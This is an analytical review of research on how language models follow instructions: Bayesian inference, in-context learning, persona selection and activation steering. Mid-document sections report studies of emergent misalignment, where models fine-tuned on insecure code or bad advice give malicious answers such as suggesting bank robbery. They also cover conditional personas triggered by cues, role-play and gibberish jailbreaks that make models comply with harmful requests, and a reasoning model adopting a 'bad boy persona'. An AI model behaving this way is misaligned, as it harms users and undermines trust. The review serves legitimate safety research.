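Each demand adds the same amount to the log-odds, about 1.39. But the first three demands raise the belief by only 6 percentage points, and the next two raise it by 45. Someone who tested a version with three demands might conclude that the instruction hardly works, then add two more and get a keeper about half the time. Greedy decoding could make the change even sharper.

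The same calculation suggests why behaviour also changes in ways the instruction didn't specify. Once the logbook is the likely concept, the usual features of logbooks become likely too, including short sentences and no mention of satellites.

The table assumes that the demands are independent given the concept, which is clearly false. After "you are the keeper of a lighthouse logbook", a demand to open with the wind direction is much less surprising and tells us less. Under the independence assumption, writing the same demand eight times would bring the belief to 98%, even though seven of the copies add no information. Tong and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting an instruction copied into every example as a single piece of evidence.

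The table is compatible with the finding that models meet a smaller share of demands when they receive more of them, if identifying the task and carrying it out are separate problems. An eighth demand could make it almost certain that the user wants a keeper, while also adding one more demand that the model could fail to meet. So the Bayesian account explains only part of compliance.

### A formula for examples and steering

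Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first released in 2025, tested the log-odds formula on real language models. They propose that examples in the prompt add evidence, whereas steering shifts the prior, because a direction added to the activations pushes the same way whatever the prompt is. The two effects should then add up:

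$$\text{log-odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the prior log-odds, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $N$ is the number of examples. The researchers fit $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the data.

If the examples were independent and equally informative, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. But earlier studies found that each example helps less than the one before. If the $n$th example adds an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, the total grows roughly as $N^{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, 100 times as many examples would provide only about ten times as much evidence. This correction makes the formula fit much better, but it comes from observing models and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

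Most prompts consisted of up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", with yes-or-no answers that matched a particular trait. The main experiment used five traits that the models would not normally show. A further set included traits they show readily, such as an interest in science or music. In another task, the models had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples switched the labels. For each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities over 100 random sets of examples. They then fitted the formula to the results at most of the steering strengths and used it to predict the results at the rest.

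On the five main traits, the predictions for Llama-3.1-8B had an average correlation of 0.98 with the results, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was almost the same for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.96 for the switched labels and 0.87 for the traits that the models show readily. For the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which took on the traits after only a few examples, it was 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed before an answer that matched the trait became more likely than not.

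These correlations are weaker evidence for Bayesian inference than they look. The researchers fitted the formula separately for each model and dataset, and most of the steering strengths they held out were close to ones they had used for fitting. They also fitted averages, which hide a lot of variation between individual prompts. More importantly, an S-shaped curve could equally describe a model that gradually learns something new. A model is unlikely to have a stored task in which good financial news counts as "negative", yet the formula fits the switched labels nearly as well as the traits.

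The better evidence is that the effects of steering and examples add together. A given amount of steering shifted the log-odds by the same amount whether the prompt contained two examples or twenty. However, when the steering was too strong, the answers drifted towards chance, and in the small model phi-4-mini steering had no clear effect.

None of these experiments used written instructions, and most allowed only two answers. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to ordinary prose. The researchers gave a model a story one sentence at a time and asked after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening it was on a scale from 0 to 10. Linear probes could predict these ratings from the model's activations before it received the question. Steering towards happiness changed how the ratings developed over the rest of the story. But the researchers note that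 the amount of evidence varies enormously between passages, which makes the changes hard to predict with a formula. The demands in a system prompt presumably vary just as much.

### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

The order of the examples in a prompt matters a great deal. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. Order should not matter if the parts of a prompt are independent given the concept, because the evidence from each part would add up to the same total in any order. Xie and colleagues' theory leaves some room for order effects because it treats the examples as only approximately independent.

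Direct tests of belief updating have also found errors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models' beliefs are consistent with each other and whether they match the correct answers, and found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that models do infer hidden structure as evidence accumulates, and that larger models are better at it. But on a coin-toss task, larger models could make more extreme predictions than the evidence justified.

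A defender of the Bayesian account can fairly reply that it concerns the weights the next-token distribution implicitly gives to concepts, and that a model might weigh concepts sensibly without being good at probability problems. But researchers then need an independent way to measure those weights. Otherwise, they could explain any result afterwards by saying that the model inferred a different concept, just as they could by saying that it recombined familiar patterns.

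The Bayesian account may also be right about only some cases. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a distinction that researchers drew in 2023 between task recognition and task learning. A model can recognise a familiar task from examples even when their labels are wrong, which suggests that it had already learned the task. Models can also learn pairings of inputs and labels that were not available from pre-training. The Bayesian account is a natural explanation of recognition, while the weight-update account tries to explain learning.

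### How attention can imitate a training step

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which means they measure the error on some examples and change the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can produce the effect of such a step without changing any parameters. The proof concerns linear regression, a simple task in which a hidden matrix $W$ turns each input $x_i$ into an output $y_i = W x_i$. The prompt contains $N$ input-output pairs and a new input $x_q$, whose output the model has to predict.

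1. Suppose that we trained a separate model on the $N$ pairs, starting from $W = 0$. Its error is $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \|W x_i - y_i\|^2$.
2. One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $W$ to $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$.
3. The model's prediction for the new input is therefore $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$.
4. An attention head also takes a weighted sum over earlier positions. If it measures relevance by $x_i \cdot x_q$, collects the outputs $y_i$ and scales the total by $\eta/N$, it computes exactly the same sum.

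For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and $\eta$ is 0.4. A gradient step gives $W = 0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, so the prediction is 6. The attention head weights the outputs 2 and 4 by 3 and 6, adds the results to get 30, and multiplies by 0.2, which also gives 6.

The equivalence requires linear attention. Ordinary attention has an extra step, the softmax, which turns the weights into positive fractions that add up to one.

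Von Oswald and colleagues then trained single linear attention layers on many random regression problems. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, so training can find this solution by itself. Networks with more layers could do better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs usefully. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in full models.

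### Do real language models work this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, accept that attention can imitate gradient descent, but doubt that language models use it this way. The networks in the earlier work were trained only on regression problems laid out as pairs, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would need some matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real ones are far less sparse. The right scale, $\eta/N$, also depends on the number of examples in the prompt, and it is unclear how a model would arrive at it. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) adds that arguments from linear attention often don't specify which error the supposed training step reduces, or on what data.

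Shen and colleagues also compared the two processes in LLaMA-7B on four text classification datasets. They either put up to eight examples in the prompt, or trained the model on the same examples and left them out of the prompt. Then they compared the ten most likely tokens under each method. These tokens overlapped less between prompting and training than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The order of the examples also had a larger effect in a prompt than in training. It has no effect in standard gradient descent, because each step uses the average error over all examples.

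This comparison may exaggerate the difference. Training on so few examples tends to overfit. On a set of news stories, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples, compared with 69% with 512. The hypothetical training step inside the model might also affect only some of the parameters, and Shen and colleagues could test only a few of the possibilities. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis, which seems right.

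In-context learning does not require attention. Xie and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network without attention, on their artificial text. With the smallest vocabulary, an LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for the best Transformer. The researchers suggest this may be because LSTMs suit the way they generated the text.

### The prompt as a patch to the weights

More recent work drops the restriction to regression and to linear attention. In *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google proved that the effect of any prompt on a layer is the same as that of a small change to the layer's parameters. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for a token $x$ on its own, and $A(C, x)$ the output when the prompt $C$ comes before it. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying this output by a matrix $W$. We want a change $\Delta W$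 that gives the same result without the prompt:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C, x)$$

The smallest change that does this is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ confirms this, because the denominator cancels and leaves $W[A(C,x) - A(x)]$, the difference that the prompt made. In one dimension, if $W$ is 2 and the prompt raises the attention output from 3 to 4, the result rises from 6 to 8. The formula gives a patch of 2/3, and $(2 + 2/3) \times 3$ is also 8. The patch is a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change, because it is the product of two vectors.

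Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues extended the proof to several current designs in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025). They tested it on an instruction almost as odd as the lighthouse one, asking two small Gemma 3 models for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. When they removed the prompt and patched the parameters instead, they got almost exactly the same next-token probabilities.

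This doesn't explain how a model learns an unusual instruction on the spot, though it sounds as if it does. To compute the patches, the researchers first run the model with the prompt and record its activations, then solve for parameters that reproduce them. They have to repeat this for every token of the answer, and each patch also absorbs the part of the answer that the model has already written. If the model had ignored the robot and written a cheerful forecast, there would have been patches that reproduced that too. Like the result that any writer has an equivalent next-token predictor, the theorem is true of every possible behaviour, so we can't use it to predict which behaviour will occur. Goldwaser and colleagues also point out that infinitely many other patches would give the same output.

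Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the model never computes the patch, and that their result holds for any prompt and even for an untrained network. They also describe how the patch grows with a longer prompt as a series of gradient steps, but note that any series of additions can be written that way.

Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. In a small network trained on regression, the patches pointed in much the same direction as the changes from training on the examples, and reduced the error at a similar rate. They also looked for one fixed patch that could replace a prompt for every new input. In a one-layer network, a patch based on 100 inputs worked well on inputs it had not been fitted to. The claim that a fixed patch exists is much stronger, because it could turn out to be false. If one patch made a large model play the lighthouse keeper for any question, it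 would be reasonable to say that the prompt had temporarily reprogrammed the model. Neither paper tests this for a written instruction.

### An instruction that matches no stored task

The main difficulty for the Bayesian account is that if a concept has a prior probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. Tong and colleagues point out that a model that chooses among stored tasks can therefore never select one it doesn't have, whatever the prompt contains. Xie and colleagues assumed that the right concept was among those in the training text. When they tested a network on five random concepts it had not been trained on, in-context learning failed.

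A very small prior is almost as bad. If the five lighthouse demands are one combination out of $10^{15}$ equally likely ones, and each demand multiplies the odds by 4, it would take 25 demands for the belief to pass 50%.

Unfamiliar wording is less of a problem than an unfamiliar task. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B examples that used a multiplication sign but had sums as answers. At first, the model's probabilities for the right digits changed a lot with each new example, but they stabilized as the examples accumulated. When the wrong sign varied from one example to the next, the probabilities kept changing a lot, even with dozens of examples. So consistent examples can overcome a misleading instruction if the model has already learned the task. The lighthouse instruction has no examples, and the keeper's combination of rules is new.

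The weight-update account has the same difficulty. The gradient-descent construction needs pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and the lighthouse instruction provides none, so there is no error to reduce. The networks had also been trained on many problems of the same kind, and only the hidden matrix was new. The patch theorem does cover the lighthouse instruction, but it covers every other prompt too, so it doesn't explain how the model follows this one.

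### Can concepts combine?

The natural reply is that the model needs to have learned only the parts of the task, not the whole. Xie and colleagues suggest that a concept might split into semantics and syntax, so that a model could handle a combination of the two that never occurred in training. *Beyond Prediction* cites a 2023 theory by Hahn and Goyal, in which models infer the compositional structure behind the examples.

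Suppose that instead of one concept with a prior of $10^{-15}$, the model has a separate component for each demand, each with prior odds of 1 to 1,000. An explicit written demand is strong evidence for its own component, so say it multiplies those odds by 100,000 (again an invented figure). The odds become 100 to 1, or about 99%. The probability that all five components apply is then $0.99^5$, or about 95%. The model can therefore infer a completely new combination of demands, as long as each one is familiar.

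Tong and colleagues make a similar argument for tasks with several steps. If each step is a familiar task, the error of the whole is at most the sum of the steps' errors, so one bad step can ruin the result. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on six-digit addition and asked it to add seven-digit numbers. A plan that used only operations the model had practised gave steadier results than one that required seven-digit additions along the way. The second plan did worse than no plan at all. But the researchers wrote the plans and set aside how a model would find one, which is a large part of what needs explaining when an instruction is unusual. A reasoning model can at least write out a plan before it answers, so the argument is more plausible for recent assistants than for the older models in most of these studies.

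Experiments on combining tasks have had mixed results. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on nine tasks that each combined two simpler ones. In one task, an asterisk before two words meant "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them meant "swap the words". With both signs, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each simple task and of the combination, in random order.

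Adding examples of the combined task improved accuracy, as expected, but adding examples of the simple tasks usually reduced it. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of simple examples rose from 2 to 30 per task. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and in the tasks examined, more examples of an operation made them more likely to perform it alone. We would expect this from a model that selects one of three concepts according to the evidence for each, and it counts against the idea that models combine concepts automatically. However, most of the 12 models are several generations old, and a written instruction can state that both operations apply.

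Small networks can do better with suitable training. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained Transformers on a mathematical task made of two nested steps. When the prompt first presented the steps separately, the networks could solve combinations absent from their training data. Their performance depended on exactly how the prompt presented the steps.

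The idea that concepts combine, like the view that models recombine familiar patterns, is testable only if its supporters specify the components in advance. *Beyond Prediction* makes progress on this by defining a concept's components beforehand and measuring which of them a model recovers from examples.

In the simplest version, the list of components is fixed and the components are independent, so a model should meet each demand as often in combination as it does alone. GPT-4o's results with ten mixed demands were close to that, but the results with long keyword lists contradict it. Supporters could add that components interfere with each other, but they would then have to predict which demands in the lighthouse instruction will clash before anyone runs the test.

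## Is the model playing a character?

Most of the lighthouse instruction consists of separate rules, but its first sentence names a kind of person. Lighthouse keepers in novels, memoirs and records have a lot in common, so a model that infers "the speaker is a lighthouse keeper" could change much more of its answer than the instruction mentions. Several researchers have argued that language models generally work this way, and that even the ordinary chat assistant is a character.

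### From simulators to the persona selection model

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed an early version of the idea in 2022. People with beliefs and goals write the training text, so a model can predict the next words better if it infers those beliefs and goals from the words so far. In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators", which distinguishes the model from the characters in its output. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what the model wants, because different prompts produce characters who want different things.

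In 2023, Shanahan and two co-authors recommended describing chatbots as role-playing. They compared a chatbot to someone playing twenty questions who never settles on an object and only gives answers that fit the earlier ones. In "the void" (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist added that developers had cast the model as a helpful AI assistant, a character who barely existed in the training text, and didn't specify most of that character's inner life, so the model has to fill the gaps from the training text, including science fiction about AI.

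Marks and colleagues built on this work in February 2026 with the persona selection model. They claim that a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it is reasonable to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and preferences, as one would for a character in a novel, but are more wary of attributing beliefs to the model itself.

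They also give a rule for predicting the effects of training. For each example, ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. (This is Bayesian updating again, with training examples as the evidence.)

### Which traits should the keeper have?

A system prompt is also evidence about the speaker, so the same rule should apply to the lighthouse instruction. The keeper should have traits that keepers in the training text share, even on subjects the instruction doesn't mention. Questions unrelated to logbooks test this better than checking whether the keeper avoids satellites, because any sensible reading of the instruction would lead to that. The keeper should lean towards quiet places when suggesting holidays, give more cautious investment advice than the usual Assistant does, and correct an email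 in a more formal, slightly dated style.

Only the first sentence describes a person, so removing it should remove most of these traits. Replacing the keeper with a racing driver should change the traits without affecting how often the model writes "because". The account would be hard to defend if the keeper's advice on unrelated subjects were the same as the Assistant's, or if the rules about wind, bells and "because" produced the same traits without the keeper. Supporters could still say that the model is playing the usual Assistant, who is doing an impression of a keeper. But any result would fit their account unless they decided beforehand which of the two performances to expect.

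Ren, Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing such a prediction in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026). They gave models a description of a user and asked what that user would choose. In one case, the description mentioned only whether the user liked or avoided risk, and the choice was between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. Changing the user's attitude to risk shifted unrelated choices in all 13 models they tested.

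When five open models were also told that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter, 38–76% of 477 test cases still shifted by more than 15 percentage points. Stating a definite preference reduced this to at most 3.6%. In a simulated investment decision, the models were told that the user didn't care about colour and that the brochure colours were random. Describing the user as a risk-taker still raised the probability of choosing the riskier fund by 95 points when its brochure was vivid and the other fund's was muted, but by only 70 points when the colours were swapped. Two of the models with large gaps correctly reported the user's neutrality at least 97% of the time.

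These results support the prediction that asking for one trait brings in others. They fit less well with the idea of a coherent character. A novelist who had decided that a gambler was indifferent to colour would stop giving the gambler bright phone cases. Changing the user's time preference also shifted most choices between horizontal and vertical layouts, and it is hard to think of a type of person who would explain that. A simpler explanation is that the models associate certain words with each other, such as "risk" and "vivid", and these associations affect the choice whether or not they suit the person described.

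### When narrow training spreads

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model comes from a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer thousands of coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

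Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice also causes it. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. When tested on 44 unrelated questions, the copies trained on wrong answers in any field were broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers were not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

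To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then tested them by steering. The most effective one was usually active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed them. Several of the other effective features were related to sarcasm.

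The feature seems to come from ordinary text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

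According to the persona account, people who slip flaws into code without being asked are more likely than others to be malicious or sarcastic, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like them. The steering results are good evidence for this, because they show that a representation of bad characters helps cause the behaviour. But Wang and colleagues found that different training sets led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature, so the models did not all take on the same character.

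### Why asking for the bad behaviour prevents the spread

If a training example affects a model through what it implies about the speaker, changing that implication should change what the model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then removed the prompt for testing. The models still learned to write insecure code, but they were misaligned on other subjects much less often than models trained without the prompt. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praising real bullying teaches bullying.

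The content of the prompt matters. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error prevented the spread, but a very similar one saying that users often ask for code did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a small model to associate "You are Alice" with capital letters and "You are Bob" with Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations then worked as inoculations, although they had not worked before this training.

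However, Tan and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't involve characters: the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In their simplest experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capitals. With the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered new requests in English. Inoculating against capitals also worked, though writing in capitals has little to do with anyone's character. The two explanations are compatible, since describing an evil speaker is one way to make evil answers less surprising, but the one about surprise covers more cases.

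Later work found that the bad behaviour often remained. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Wang and colleagues had nearly eliminated misaligned answers through further training on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after further training on up to 10,000 good chat examples, models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks.

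Inoculated models also misbehaved when prompts were worded like the inoculation prompt, even if they meant the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for an invented word that marked bad examples. Prompts that negated the inoculation often still triggered the behaviour, though how strongly varied widely between training runs. An actor would not confuse "you are evil" with "you are not evil". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts trigger the behaviour most strongly when their activations are closest to those of the inoculation context, and that this closeness predicts the effect better than the text alone.

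Dubiński and colleagues call these patterns "conditional personas", which is a fair description but stretches the idea of a character. The training text contains many villains, but presumably few people who are decent until someone mentions a particular topic, such as fish.

### Can a description alone change behaviour?

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the model trains on examples of the behaviour. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, instead trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of these seven chatbots' answers. The test prompt named a chatbot and asked a question in English, without saying how that chatbot should answer.

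Repeating one description of each chatbot 300 times had no clear effect. With 300 different paraphrases instead, the largest GPT-3 model responded correctly 17% of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before training. Larger models did better than smaller ones. The best score was 9% when the prompt named only the company behind a chatbot, which required the model to combine two facts.

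The descriptions had a larger effect when reinforcement learning followed. Berglund and colleagues gave a small model a small reward for writing positive film reviews and one about ten times as large for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 steps, a copy trained on the descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, while a copy trained without them never found the larger reward.

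Marks and colleagues cite the Pangolin result as evidence that a model can learn about the Assistant from statements as well as examples. The result shows that a model can act on a stated fact about a named speaker. But the success rate was a modest 17%, and the model was GPT-3, a base model from 2020. The experiment also didn't test whether Pangolin acquired traits that the descriptions left out, such as a preference for the metric system, so a model that had only linked the name "Pangolin" to German would have done equally well.

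### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

If personas exist inside a model, researchers should be able to find them in its activations. In *Persona vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They recorded a model's activations under prompts that asked for a trait and under others that discouraged it, and took the average difference. Adding this difference to the model's activations produces the trait. Marks and colleagues stress that training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt all move the activations along the same directions. A system prompt and a bad training set may therefore change the Assistant in partly the same way.

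The persona selection model implies that base models should already have all the ingredients of the Assistant, as *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this by showing that vectors taken from early in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B could still steer the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes for emotion work equally well in base and post-trained models. This is weaker support, because any model that predicts fiction well would need to represent emotions, whether or not the Assistant is a character.

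Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed map of the characters a model can play in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default Assistant was close to the evaluator and consultant end. They then defined the assistant axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activations and the average over all the roles.

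Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen3-32B normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered somewhat away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests when a prompt assigned them a bad character. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time.

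Lu and colleagues also added the axis to two base models while they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose, so the axis already meant something like "helpful professional" before post-training. They found nearly identical main directions in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2, but this comparison is less convincing because the base model was processing answers that the post-trained version had written.

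They found that in Llama 3.3, the hermit is one of the roles furthest from the Assistant, along with the ghost and the leviathan. The lighthouse keeper in the instruction might be close to these roles. In another test, role-playing models that were further from the Assistant were more likely to answer a harmful question in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. A model playing the keeper might therefore be slightly easier to talk into something harmful, which nobody writing the instruction would have wanted. The role itself also matters, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

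The model's position also depended mostly on the user's latest message. Practical requests kept it near the Assistant, while emotional confessions, questions about its own nature and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. Those conversations had no system prompt, but if the same holds with one, asking the keeper to fix a spreadsheet should produce an answer with fewer of the keeper's traits.

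The directions that distinguish these roles account for only 19–34% of the variation in the model's activations during ordinary chats. Even if this map of roles is right, most of the variation reflects other things, probably including the content and grammar of the answer.

### Could the account explain any result?

In the online discussion of the persona selection model in 2026, a critic objected that a supporter could have explained the opposite result too. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, the supporter could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not saboteurs. The critic asked for surprising predictions made in advance. One of the persona selection model's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, because the code adds flaws for no apparent reason. The author estimated that about a sixth of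 the examples give everyone full access to a file without being asked. The critic had already pointed out that programmers in a hurry do this to get rid of error messages.

Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The critic admitted that the opposite result would have been hard to present as a success for the idea that the model is playing a character.

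Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also became misaligned. Based on the rule of Marks and colleagues, I would have expected the Assistant to become eccentric, not malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model picks up malicious intent from these answers, but they give no independent reason to expect this.

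Marks and colleagues also offer explanations for behaviour that doesn't fit any character. When a model ranks 9.11 above 9.9, they attribute the error to the author's limits, not the character's. Certain strings of gibberish make models comply with harmful requests, and Marks and colleagues compare this to getting the author drunk. Both explanations are plausible, but together they let the account accommodate most results that might otherwise count against it.

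### Rules that describe nobody

The account does little to explain how the model follows most of the lighthouse instruction. No familiar type of person avoids the word "because" or gives the population of Portugal in ship's bells. A supporter could say that the Assistant tries to follow such rules because it is conscientious. But Marks and colleagues expect only the Assistant's intentions to be human-like, and how well it carries them out depends on the underlying model's abilities, so their account can't predict which rules the model will break.

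In the same online discussion, another reader asked whether choosing between overlapping rules is a trait of the character, like the judgement of a skilled professional, or a separate process. If it is a trait, failures should look like poor judgement. If it is separate, the model should drop rules in ways that make no sense for the character. Existing evidence points to a separate process, because repeating format demands at the end of a prompt often restored compliance even though the repetition added no information about who was speaking.

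Lu and colleagues found similar evidence when they stopped two models from moving too far from the Assistant end of the axis. This cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing the models' combined performance on four tests of ability, including IFEval, the standard test of formal instructions. Researchers can apparently limit the character without damaging the ability to follow rules, although IFEval contains few demands as odd as the keeper's.

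### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether understanding the Assistant is enough to understand the chatbot. At one extreme, the model is an alien creature, a "shoggoth", with aims of its own, and the Assistant is a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. In between, it might have a simple mechanism for switching characters. In their example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a liar, or switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the chatbot would mislead users although neither character lied.

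Marks and colleagues' own observations are mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. The Opus 5 episode looks similar, and both fit the operating system view. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it had to continue a user's message about a coin toss. The Assistant would get a harmless probability problem if the coin landed heads, but would have to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while its base model was typically close to even. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues note that both extreme views can explain this, either as aims of the model itself or as the character's traits affecting other text.

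Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the account will still apply after heavier reinforcement learning. A network can learn to play chess from rewards alone, without any characters to imitate, so enough training of this kind could produce goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona. But adapting an existing character may remain the easiest way for training to succeed. They had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

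Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that characters survive at least a little reinforcement learning. They rewarded versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving bad answers. The models became misaligned, and some of their written reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". But the training was short, used a model from early 2025, and rewarded behaviour that many characters in the training text already show. Months of reward for finishing long software projects would be a harder test, because few characters in the training text behave like an AI agent.

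## What does an instruction change inside the model?

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write. But an instruction can affect the answer only through the activations, so researchers can also look for its effects there. The model might, for example, condense the instruction into a record, perhaps a single direction, that later layers act on. If so, researchers could copy the record into a run without the instruction and get the same behaviour. The model might instead form a record but make little use of it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a linear probe, because it would detect the record in both.

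### How to extract a function vector

The best-known candidate for such a record is the function vector, a direction built from the outputs of a few attention heads that makes a model perform a task. Eric Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 for tasks that the prompt conveys through examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended it to written instructions. For the task of naming capital cities, the original method has five steps:

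1. Give the model lists such as "Q: Japan A: Tokyo Q: Chile A: Santiago Q: Egypt A:" and keep 100 that it completes correctly. Record what each attention head outputs at the last token, and average this over the lists.
2. Shuffle the answers in other lists, so that Japan might go with Santiago. These lists no longer reveal the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled list, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. Repeat this for every head.
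4. Take the 20 heads with the highest scores and add up their averages. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add the vector to the residual stream, about a third of the way up the layers, while the model processes only "Q: Egypt A:". If the model answers "Cairo", the vector has supplied the missing task.

The score in step 3 is called the causal indirect effect. For a head $h$ with average output $\bar a_h$, a shuffled list $\tilde p$ and a right answer that begins with token $y$, it is

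$$\text{CIE}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

As a made-up example, if the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.04 after a shuffled list, and 0.11 when the head's output is replaced, the head's score is the difference, 0.07. The two runs differ only in that output, so the score measures the effect of replacing it, not just a correlation.

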